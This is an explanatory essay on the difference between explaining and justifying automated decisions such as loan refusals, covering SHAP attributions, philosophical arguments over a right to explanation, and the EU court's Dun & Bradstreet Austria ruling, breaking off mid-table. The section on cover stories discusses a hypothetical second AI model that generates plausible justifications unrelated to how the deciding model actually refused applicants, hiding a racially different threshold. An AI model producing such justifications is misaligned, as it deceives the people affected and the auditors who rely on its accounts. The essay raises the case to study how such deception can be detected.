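# Explaining an AI system and justifying its decisions to the people affected, and what participatory design contributes

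## What it means to explain a decision and what it means to justify it

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a place on a course or a benefit. Some of these systems apply rules that people wrote. Others are statistical models that a computer fits to records of past cases, and these may be too complex for even their developers to follow step by step. Often the system only produces a score or a recommendation, and an institution acts on it. The person affected may want both an explanation and a justification from the institution. An explanation describes how the system, or the decision process around it, actually produced the outcome. A justification gives reasons to accept the outcome, or the use of the system at all, as right or legitimate.

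Research on explainable AI has focused mostly on explanation, especially on describing a system's internals (its code, weights, rules and intermediate computations) rather than its inputs, outputs and effects on people. A smaller group of researchers, drawing on philosophy and law, argues that the people affected need justification at least as much. Participatory design, an older tradition, invites those people to help design the system. The example of a refused loan can introduce all three.

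### A refused loan, explained

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, imagine a bank whose model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, based on facts such as income, employment and credit history. The bank refuses everyone whose estimated probability exceeds a threshold. One applicant earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has recently defaulted twice. Her estimated probability is 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the bank refuses her.

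A common way to explain such a result is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on an idea from game theory, the Shapley value. For this applicant the attribution reads:

0.4 (base value) + 0.2 (low income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

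The base value is the model's average prediction, the best guess about an applicant before anything is known about them. SHAP then adds the facts about the applicant one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. Because the size of the change can depend on which facts came before, SHAP averages over every possible order.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the averaging with a shared taxi. If Alice orders the car, the fare starts at 10 dollars and Bob's joining adds 10. If Bob, who has a worse rating, orders it, the fare starts at 15 dollars and Alice's joining adds 5. Alice's share is the average of 10 and 5, or 7.50 dollars, and Bob's is the average of 10 and 15, or 12.50 dollars. The shares add up to the fare of 20 dollars, just as the applicant's shares add up to 0.8. Lundberg and Lee proved that this averaging is the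 only additive attribution that meets three conditions: the shares sum to the output, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

The applicant learns from the attribution that her defaults weighed most, her income came next and her job helped a little, but not what would have been enough to get the loan. In special cases, such as a linear model with independent inputs, the +0.2 for her income is also the amount by which her score would drop if she earned an average income, but this doesn't hold in general. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) gives an insurance example in which the attributions are a poor guide to the effect of changes. For one policyholder, the SHAP shares of the four features the person could change summed to about −0.002. Yet changes to such features could lower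 the predicted loss ratio from 0.40 to between 0.34 and 0.17. SHAP had compared the building's prediction with the average, but the policyholder needed to know how altering the building would change the prediction.

Attributions may also explain less well than they seem to. The uniqueness proof holds only once someone has chosen what to compare a case with. In credit scoring, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, the Shapley rule leaves open which successful applicants a lender should compare a refused one with, and the reasons depend on that choice. Different methods can also disagree. LIME, a rival to SHAP, fits a simple linear model to the system's behaviour around one case. When *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied both methods to a credit-risk model, the two shared eight of their top ten features, but home ownership,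 which LIME ranked first, came eleventh under SHAP.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe cases in which SHAP misleads. Take a model with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 3/2 when the second is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. When both inputs are 1, only a change to the first can alter the output, yet SHAP gives the first input a share of 0 and the second a share of 0.25. The first input's share is 0 because learning it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 when it comes first in the order and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 when it comes second, and these changes average to zero. The second input does shift the expectation of someone who does not yet know the first, but a refused applicant wants to know what made the difference in her case, and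 here the attribution points to the wrong input.

Accuracy matters because lenders have legal duties to explain their decisions. US credit rules require them to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal. These reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to wording cited by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. A lender could fully satisfy that wording and still leave the applicant with no idea why those factors should count against her.

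### The same refusal, justified

Even if the applicant accepts every number in the sum, she can still ask why 0.8 is too high. Tajouri and colleagues sketch what the bank might answer. Its credit policy aims to keep applicants from taking on financial risk they cannot bear. It set its income threshold using statistical models and regulatory guidelines, to balance access to credit against responsible lending. Applicants who fall just short can have another product, or a fresh assessment once their income data change. Unlike the sum, this answer includes a purpose for the threshold, the interests it protects and options for borderline cases. A reasonable person could accept this answer and still want the loan.

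This justification may still not be good enough for the applicant to accept. The sketch leaves out the bank's own interest in getting its money back, and the phrase "statistical models and regulatory guidelines" refers to reasons more than it states them. But she can now respond to the bank's reasoning by arguing that a smaller loan would meet the same purpose, or that the policy protects her from a risk she is willing to take.

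The need for such an argument is clearest in the choice of threshold. A bank cannot know in advance who will repay, so it has to act on probabilities and accept some mistakes. If the model's estimates are well calibrated, one in five applicants with an estimated default risk of 0.8 would repay. Lowering the threshold for refusal turns away more people who would have repaid, while raising it admits more who will default. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call the choice of how much of this risk to accept an ethical decision that falls to the decision maker. More data may improve the risk estimates, but they will not show how many good borrowers a bank may refuse to avoid one who defaults.

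Nobody can therefore derive the justification from the explanation. If the bank's threshold were 0.85, the attribution for this applicant would be the same, but she would have the loan. Nobody can derive the explanation, including the figure of +0.3, from the justification either. Two banks could adopt the same policy, word for word, and apply it with different models, one relying on past defaults and the other on income.

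A decision can be fully explained without being justified. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent rule that allocates donor organs on medically and socially accepted grounds, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone can understand this rule, but understanding it gives them a reason to trust it less.

Explanation and justification are therefore independent, but a justification usually rests on some factual claim about the process, and an explanation can show that claim to be false. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software filters out job applicants who live outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby to support the local economy, but the filter may serve to keep out poorer or minority candidates. Finding out requires knowing something about what the filter does. Similarly, if the bank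 says it considers only ability to repay, but its model turns out to penalise certain surnames, the justification fails.

### Description and norm

Hénin and Le Métayer draw the contrast most sharply. According to Tajouri and colleagues, they treat an explanation as a transfer of knowledge from the system to the person who asks. It is descriptive and intrinsic, because it concerns only the system. A justification is normative and extrinsic, because it judges whether an outcome is good against a reference outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. In a dialogue modelled on their approach, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45 per cent of income, a ceiling it traces to consumer credit regulation. The applicant objects that a new permanent job has raised her income. The bank replies that the ceiling exists to prevent over-indebtedness and that fairness requires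 the same standard for everyone. By this point they are no longer discussing the model. On this view, more detail about the system's internals could never justify the decision, because the standard for judging it lies outside the system.

Tajouri and colleagues keep the distinction but disagree on two points. They deny that a justification must appeal to an external norm, and they tie it to seeking the recipient's agreement through argument. (They also distinguish four models of justification, which they apply to French university admissions.) But if winning agreement were all that mattered, the company with the address filter would have justified itself as soon as its story convinced people. It seems better to say that a justification offers reasons that people ought to accept, and to test by experiment whether they do.

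*Argumentation and explanation in the law* raises a more basic objection from legal theory, that justifying a decision and explaining it rationally differ in purpose and not in content. The same grounds justify a ruling when the judge states them and explain it when a commentator reports them as the judge's own. This is right about decisions that somebody made for reasons, such as a loan officer's. But a SHAP attribution describes how a fitted function responds to inputs, not anyone's reasons. A person would have to add the claim that recent defaults are a fair ground for refusal before the +0.3 attributed to them could support the decision.

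### One decision or the whole system

One can explain or justify either a single decision or the model as a whole. The attribution above explains a single decision. To explain the whole model, one can average the absolute values of each input's SHAP shares over many applicants. In the example by Tajouri and colleagues, the averages are 0.55 for recent defaults, 0.35 for income and 0.22 for employment. An applicant can learn from these figures what the model generally relies on, but not whether each input counted for or against her.

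Justification has the same two levels. The bank can defend this refusal, or it can defend using the model on all applicants. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, apply the word only to the whole model. They ask whether it is reliable and whether its use is fair and legitimate, and they leave establishing reliability to experts, since ordinary applicants cannot test a model's error rates. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, allow both levels. Their wider usage is more convenient here, and "system-level justification" will mean the public reasons for using a system at all and for distributing its benefits and burdens as it does.

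A lender can follow its policy faithfully and explain each refusal clearly and accurately, yet still produce a pattern of decisions that is hard to defend. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested credit models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The simplest model, a logistic regression that people can read, did not use sensitive attributes. Its disparate-impact ratio, which is the rate of favourable outcomes in a disadvantaged group divided by the rate among everyone else, was still only 0.67. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 with only a small loss of accuracy, so the lender could not defend the disparity as necessary.

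Attributions give little help at this level. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compared SHAP with a causal analysis of real US mortgage data. The causal analysis put the direct effect of race on refusals at 1.9 percentage points, with a further 6.1 points through inputs such as credit score and debt relative to income. SHAP attributed 0.8 points to race and the rest to the financial inputs, which reflect both genuine risk and inherited disadvantage in unknown proportions. System-level justification has to address how much of that mixture a lender may fairly act on.

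### What an affected person can do

Recourse is what an applicant can do to get a better decision in future, such as raising her monthly income by 100 euros. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision, might give her that target. Contestation is a demand that the bank review or revoke a decision it has already made, perhaps because one of the two defaults belongs to somebody else. An amended Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 supports this kind of contestation. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors.

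Explanation and justification both come after the bank has chosen its model, data and threshold. Participatory design involves the people who will use a system, or bear its consequences, in shaping it. Past and prospective borrowers might help decide whether a default during an illness should count, where the threshold should lie and who should hear borderline cases. Alfrink and colleagues likewise want AI systems to be open to human intervention during design as well as after a decision. Such participation is meant to bring out objections while the bank can still act on them, and to give a refused applicant better reason to respect a rule that people in her position helped to write. Judging whether it has done so requires knowing who took part and whether they could change anything.

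The cases raise three questions. Can people know what a system does to them without knowing how it works internally, as borrowers might by pooling and comparing their results? Can an institution justify its decisions by defending its policy and its model's track record, even if nobody can interpret the model? Does participation help justify a decision, or does it only make a refusal easier to bear?

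## The philosophical dispute over whether affected people are owed the internals, reasons, or neither

In 2009 Washington, D.C., began to evaluate its schoolteachers with IMPACT, a complex proprietary model, and used the results to help decide whom to fire. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues lost their jobs this way, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. She assumed that a justification requires an explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. They also disagree about whether the city owed her colleagues an account of how the model worked, reasons for thinking its results were right, or neither.

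### A right to explanation

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives an influential argument for a duty to explain, based on a general account of rights. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and people have one only if the limit protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

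1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to put their interests to decision-makers, to plan around the rules and to challenge mistakes.
2. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten this interest in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.
3. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
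5. Therefore people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Kafka's *The Trial* illustrates a lack of informed self-advocacy. Josef K. never learns the charge against him, so he cannot answer it or work out how he might have avoided it.

Much of what Vredenburgh calls explanation is justification in the sense used above. Institutions would owe people the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. They would also owe some causal information about what generally leads to the result the rule is meant to select for, such as loan repayment. They would not owe the causal history of a particular decision, let alone code or weights. Objections to a right to the internals therefore do not apply to the right to explanation that Vredenburgh, its leading defender, proposes.

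The premise that explanations do better than other information needs the most defence, because other evidence of wrongdoing is often easier to get. Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. He took a personality test for each and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that score, without an explanation from any employer. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family. Someone who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. To object, she needs the employer's reason for using the score. This seems right, but it supports a claim only to reasons, not to the formula.

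### What it would cost, and who could use it

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations do good but doubts that the good is large or attainable enough to establish a right. With complex systems, nobody may be able to say reliably which factors made a difference. Even if a bank truthfully tells an applicant that it refused her because she lacked a long-term loan history, she can't judge whether that was fair without knowing why loan history counted. It may indicate responsible borrowing, or it may only correlate with wealth. But a machine has no reasons to give, and Taylor compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained. A serious right would also expose banks, employers and agencies to far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

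In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that such a right is either superfluous, impossible to obtain or a poor way to secure what its defenders want. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

The objection about reasons is weaker than it looks because, although the model has no reasons, the lender that chose to use loan history can explain that choice. Taylor observes that companies often keep such reasons secret too. This secrecy supports requiring disclosure, since a company can reveal what it has chosen to hide.

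A simple explanation can also be useful. Vredenburgh cites an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. A seasonal worker who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she had no income and rightly claimed support. Once campaigners publicised the method, people who received mistaken debt notices could correct them without knowing the details of how the government had produced them.

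Refusals that only an explanation would expose as faulty may be rare, but neither the applicant nor the bank can tell in advance which ones they are. This supports letting people ask for explanations. It does not show that every institution must explain everything, and Vredenburgh does not claim so. Where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or withholds entitlements, the right to an explanation can rule out opaque procedures altogether. A single employer's rejection matters less, so the duty to explain may arise only once hiring figures suggest discrimination. Outcomes therefore count in this scheme, as Taylor wants, but they are not enough on their own, because figures on who gets loans will not help a person whose file contains somebody else's default.

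A different objection, which Huang and Grote attribute to Grote and Paulo, is that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which lay people cannot be assumed to have. If an explanation is valuable only to those who can use it, most affected people gain little from a right to one. This objection is strong against giving a refused applicant a list of SHAP values, but weaker against telling a welfare claimant that the agency averages her income.

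Vredenburgh proposes giving people free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, is warier of experts because governments often hire an AI system's interpreters from the firms that build such systems, and these interpreters gain power over both officials and the public.

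Even independent experts may not settle much. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was unusually open about its Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk of maltreatment when someone refers a child to the authorities. As Pamuk recounts, the designers reported that the tool reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found disparities that had shrunk only because staff mistrusted the scores. An advocate can find a missing signature, but statisticians have no special authority on whether a family's past use of public services is a fair ground for investigating it.

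### The double standard

Zerilli and colleagues argue that it is arbitrary to ask more of machines than of people unless there is a relevant difference between them. People who demand to see a machine's internals rarely demand the equivalent from a loan officer. Human decision-makers are opaque, often even to themselves, but institutions accept their decisions on the strength of stated reasons, without examining their brains.

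Babic and colleagues support the comparison with an example from American courts. An appeals judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, leans towards the police. The appeals judge still asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound, and the trial judge's actual motives are normally irrelevant.

This is a good argument against a general claim to internals. It does not count against Vredenburgh's right, which applies to opaque bureaucracies as much as to algorithms and resembles duties that human decision-makers already have. British employers, for instance, must give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks. Where human officials are held to a lower standard, consistency might just as well mean raising it. Karlan and Kugelberg similarly object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar choices elsewhere in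 science policy, but the same reply is available.

Automated systems may also differ from human decision-makers in ways that affect how transparent they should be. Günther and Kasirzadeh, whom Taylor cites, hold that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. One reason to agree is that a flaw in a shared model recurs at every branch, while a loan officer's prejudice harms only that officer's customers. Another is that a claimant can argue with an official, and Pamuk notes that automation removes this chance to speak up for oneself. But an auditor can give a model the same case twice with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer who remembers the first. Models are in this respect easier to check from outside, which weakens the case for disclosing their internals.

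### Putting justification first

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) go further and argue that justification makes transparency unnecessary. By transparency they mean openness of an algorithm's inner workings. An algorithm is justifiable, in their sense, if it helps people understand why a decision is correct, that is, which facts make it meet the standards appropriate to decisions of its kind. Their argument can be put like this:

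1. People want transparency for the sake of fair procedures, planning, contestation and trust.
2. Each of these depends on whether decisions meet the appropriate standards.
3. Knowing how an algorithm reached its output does not show this, because algorithms mostly rely on proxies for the facts that matter.
4. Knowing which facts make the decision correct does show it.
5. Therefore justifiability serves all these ends at least as well, and an algorithm that has it need not be transparent.

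They illustrate the premise about proxies with Dave, who has late-stage cancer. A reliable system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, based partly on his ethnic group. Shared meals are very important in Dave's culture, and chemotherapy would destroy his enjoyment of food. Palliative care therefore best fits his values, though his doctor has overlooked this. If the system disclosed that it had used his ethnicity, Dave might reject good advice. He and his doctor need to hear instead what chemotherapy would do to his meals.

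The example shows that an accurate explanation can mislead, but not that facts about the process are irrelevant. Another of Muralidharan and Savulescu's cases suggests that such facts are relevant. An American healthcare algorithm used expected medical spending as a stand-in for medical need when allocating resources. At the same level of spending, Black patients were sicker than white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need. Muralidharan and Savulescu are right that knowing how the algorithm calculated spending could not settle whether need was the right criterion. But a critic who did not know that it predicted spending would have struggled to say what had gone wrong.

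Babic, Savulescu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering what trust requires. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues argue that understanding is therefore unnecessary for trust, and that it is also insufficient, since a rule such as the one about red sports cars can be transparent but arbitrary. They propose basing trust on reliability together with an acceptable ethical justification for how a model distributes benefits and harms.

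This holds best where somebody can measure success. A trial compares pain in patients who took the drug with pain in those who did not. A bank never observes whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has the least evidence of its accuracy for the people most likely to complain. Kolářová and Schmude similarly argue that statistical performance can provide most of the justification in medical imaging, where there is a correct answer, but not where a system distributes opportunities by criteria that people dispute. They want institutions to present the disputed values openly. They drafted a sheet for a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers, with arguments on both sides of whether misclassification could harm the people the system targeted.

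### Public reasons for the whole system

In the tradition of public reason associated with John Rawls, people who hold political power must defend it on grounds that those subject to it could accept. Reuben Binns applies this to algorithms, arguing that decisions must not rest on "controversial propositions which citizens might reasonably reject" (quoted in Huang and Grote). According to Taylor, Seth Lazar bases the need for explainability on publicity, the requirement that the people who authorise a power be able to determine that its holders are using it legitimately and with proper authority.

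Pamuk finds both accounts too remote from politics. Binns appeals to what nobody could reasonably reject, which leaves actual citizens little to do but receive the justification. Lazar relies on procedural tests, and a bad system can pass them. When the pandemic stopped A-level exams in 2020, the British exam regulator predicted grades with an algorithm that used each school's past results and each student's rank there. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Yet the education secretary had authorised the system, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on legally protected grounds.

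Telling a student that a higher rank would have earned her an A would have revealed none of this. In Pamuk's view, the government's own account of its choices gave the public something to judge. The government had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and people could trace the losses at state schools to those aims. Protests followed, and the head of the regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

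Pamuk calls such an account a system-level justification. Officials could in principle defend an individual result, the algorithm's rule, the goal it optimises, how well they trained it for that goal, or its effects on society. Pamuk wants them to concentrate on the last three. Even experts may be unable to make intuitive sense of how the system gets from inputs to output, but officials can say what they built it to do and who gains and loses by it.

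Pamuk's proposal gives citizens more to argue about than a list of weights would, but it protects non-citizens less well. In 2025 the US State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and 1,400 visa revocations were reported in the first month and a half. Pamuk would ask how officials defined such support, whose posts they used to train the system, and how they weighed a mistaken revocation against a missed sympathiser. These are the right questions, but Pamuk lets officials appeal to partisan values and leaves the verdict to political accountability. Foreign students cannot vote, and a majority might accept poor reasons for expelling them. Binns's stricter test would serve the students better if it counts everyone subject to the officials' power, not only citizens.

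A defence of the system may also fail to justify a decision to the person affected. Huang and Grote attach justification to the model as a whole, but acknowledge that Dishaw takes the opposite view, that justifying an algorithmic decision requires conveying the reasons for that particular decision. An example from Muralidharan and Savulescu favours Dishaw. At a parole hearing, showing that a psychiatrist predicts reoffending extremely well is not enough. A prisoner who is kept in prison wants to know how it could be true that he, specifically, is still dangerous.

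Suppose a bank can defend a policy that wrongly refuses one good borrower in twenty. Its defence shows that the bank is entitled to run this risk, but gives that borrower no reason to believe her refusal was correct. For a loan, it may be enough to add that the bank applied the policy to accurate facts about her and will hear why she might be an exception, but a similar answer is not enough for a prison term. Defending a policy and defending an individual decision answer different complaints, so an institution that has done one may still owe the other.

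### The cover story

If a justification need not match how an institution reached its decision, the institution can make one up. This problem arises for Muralidharan and Savulescu, who imagine one AI model making decisions and a second generating justifications for them, whether or not the first relied on anything similar. In one of their cases, a bank's algorithm refuses Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, and the second model generates the justification that applicants in his income bracket need 720. The algorithm refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who reads one justification at a time will notice nothing wrong.

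They answer that auditors should compare the justifications across many cases, which would expose the double threshold. Publishing the algorithm might not expose it, since in an unequal society even an accurate and even-handed predictor of repayment may use race or things correlated with it. This is a good answer, and it shows that outside evidence can expose a cover story. Sometimes outcomes alone are enough. Babic and colleagues imagine a transplant queue in which 50 white patients hold the first 50 places and 50 younger, healthier Black patients hold the rest, and they note that someone might defend it as the result of a lottery. The chance of a fair lottery producing that division is about 1 in 10²⁹, so nobody would need to see the code to reject the defence. A bias that moved each patient down by two places would be much harder to detect from outcomes.

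In another, more troubling case of theirs, a bank says it refuses everyone with a score below 700, but its algorithm uses 710 for Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710. Muralidharan and Savulescu regard the bank's procedure as fair, since the banker relies on the stated threshold and would notice if the algorithm refused someone with 705. That is plausible only if the banker checks each recommendation against the threshold. If she approves whatever the algorithm recommends, the stated threshold plays no part in the decisions, and the applicants are treated fairly only by luck. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) supports a similar condition, that opaque systems may assist even high-risk decisions but should not largely replace human decision-making and leave people merely to check outputs.

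An audit of past decisions would miss the hidden threshold. Someone could find it by submitting a fictitious application from an Indian applicant with a score of 705, or by reading the rule. Checking a justification therefore requires some knowledge of the process, but often not of the internals. Inspectors may still need the internals when there are too many combinations of inputs to try, or when the institution refuses to let anyone test its system.

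In the comparison with appeals courts, Babic and colleagues admit that evidence of a bribe would make a trial judge's real motives relevant. Courts take stated reasons at face value unless something suggests they are false, in which case they can demand more. An institution that wants its own stated reasons taken at face value should accept that more can be demanded of it in the same circumstances.

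Kolářová and Schmude come closest to including this. Their definition of justification excludes generated rationalisations, and they would have an institution provide records showing that it followed its stated norms. If an agency says that its system ignores race but a decision looks racially biased, the affected person should be able to trigger a review. Public bodies would do most of the checking, since individuals lack the time and the data.

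The arguments against any right to an explanation fail, although those against a personal right to the internals succeed. Washington, D.C., owed its teachers the reasons for measuring them as it did, the facts it used about each of them, and a real chance to dispute both. It did not owe every teacher the code, but it did owe them someone independent of the city and its contractor who could test the model and, if the tests left doubt, examine its internals.

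## A refused phone contract in Austria and the legal right to an explanation

European Union law entitles people to information about some automated decisions, and lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held that it does. Under the ruling, a company must explain how it actually reached its result, but it does not have to justify that result.

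### From the refusal to the judgment

A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her finances as inadequate. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from disclosing anything further. Until then, it had provided little more than a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

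In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. It found that she could not tell from what the company had disclosed how it had arrived at her score, and that the company had at the very least not properly explained why it could say no more. The ruling was final, but the company disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK sued again to have the ruling enforced.

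The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert's list included the personal data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the company should also provide the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers.

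According to the information CK received, she had very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that if she could not verify what the company told her, any company could supply false information. In February 2022, it asked the CJEU what the law required.

The CJEU suspended the case until it had decided another, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in December 2023. Both cases concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how the SCHUFA ruling stopped credit agencies from avoiding this restriction by arguing that they only supply a number and somebody else decides. The restriction applies to an agency if the business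 that receives its score draws strongly on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Without the ruling, CK might have had a claim only against the phone operator, which had not calculated the score.

### What the company must explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU began with the wording, which differs between the EU's languages. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Polish, while the English and German words can also imply that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles". The Court drew on these words in ruling that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually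 applied to a person's data to reach a specific result.

Another article of the GDPR requires such information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. The Court also reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their GDPR rights to give their view of it and contest it. It therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Until then, some scholars had found only a limited right to be informed, because the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in its preamble.

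Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", a general description of credit scoring would not be enough in CK's case, and neither would a plausible account of why someone like her might fail a credit check. If the company did send the operator a different result from the one it sent her, it has to explain how it reached the one that led to the refusal.

According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court had each required companies to disclose only aggregate weights for the whole model. Such disclosure is unlikely to meet the CJEU's standard, which requires that the person be able to understand which of their own data the company used and how it reached their result.

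Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy the duty either, because the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would not have met the company's duty even if CK had received it. A system's complexity also does not excuse the company from explaining it. If nobody can reliably say which factors mattered, as Taylor fears, the Court in effect leaves that problem with the company that chose the system.

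For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, in which the company tells her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court did not say why it chose this form, but such an explanation needs no mathematics and does not require the company to publish its formula. If the company told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she would learn that her address had made the difference and could check that the company had the right one. The intervals on the expert's list would have served a similar purpose by showing how much her data would have to change before her value for a factor changed. However, the Court made this suggestion to one national court about one kind of case, and an accurate counterfactual can leave out other changes that would also have changed the result.

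The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states the duty slightly more strongly than the matching passage of the judgment. According to the press release, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how it used them, while the passage mentions only which data. A company that relied on that passage to send only a list of data would not be explaining a procedure or any principles.

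The Court gave CK less help with checking whether the company's explanation was true. Under a different part of Article 15, she can obtain a copy of her data, including the credit profile sent to the phone operator, and compare it with the explanation. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, so she has no guaranteed way to recalculate her score and might not detect a false explanation that is consistent with her data and the profile.

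### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to such information where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state may not decide the result in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. The right to an explanation can be limited, but the person should not be refused all information.

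Because the formula alone would not satisfy the duty, companies should often be able to explain a result without disclosing the formula. Where they cannot, an authority outside the company sees the protected material, while CK may have to argue for access to it without having seen it. The authority is better placed than CK to notice if the company's explanation does not match the formula, although the Court asked it to weigh interests, not to audit the score.

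American courts took a different approach in *Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending. According to Górski, they accepted that the tool could remain unexplained because the decision had a separate rationale. This is close to what Babic and colleagues recommend, which is to let stated reasons replace an explanation, but the CJEU did not give Dun & Bradstreet that option.

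### What the duty leaves out

Suppose the company wrote to CK: "We used your date of birth, sex and address. In another district, you would have passed." If this were true, it could well meet the standard the Court suggested. CK could still ask why her district should decide whether she gets a phone contract, how well the score predicts unpaid phone bills, and how many reliable customers the company turns away because of it. The company would not have to answer these questions, because Article 15(1)(h), as the Court interprets it, requires it to explain the decision but not to justify it.

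CK could raise her questions under other rights, since she can contest the decision and the company must process her data lawfully. The Court treats an explanation as a means of using these rights, so she must turn the facts she receives into an objection herself. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation would help her more, because it includes the main reasons for the rule.

Regulators have asked for some of those reasons. Under guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which Górski quotes, companies should explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. The CJEU cited the guidelines on other points but left this one out of its ruling. Górski also reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification of automated decisions. If other authorities follow, companies may in practice have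 to do more than the judgment requires.

### Two newer laws

Two later EU laws contain their own rights to an explanation.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person can obtain | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, its significance and its expected consequences | 25 May 2018 |
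| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
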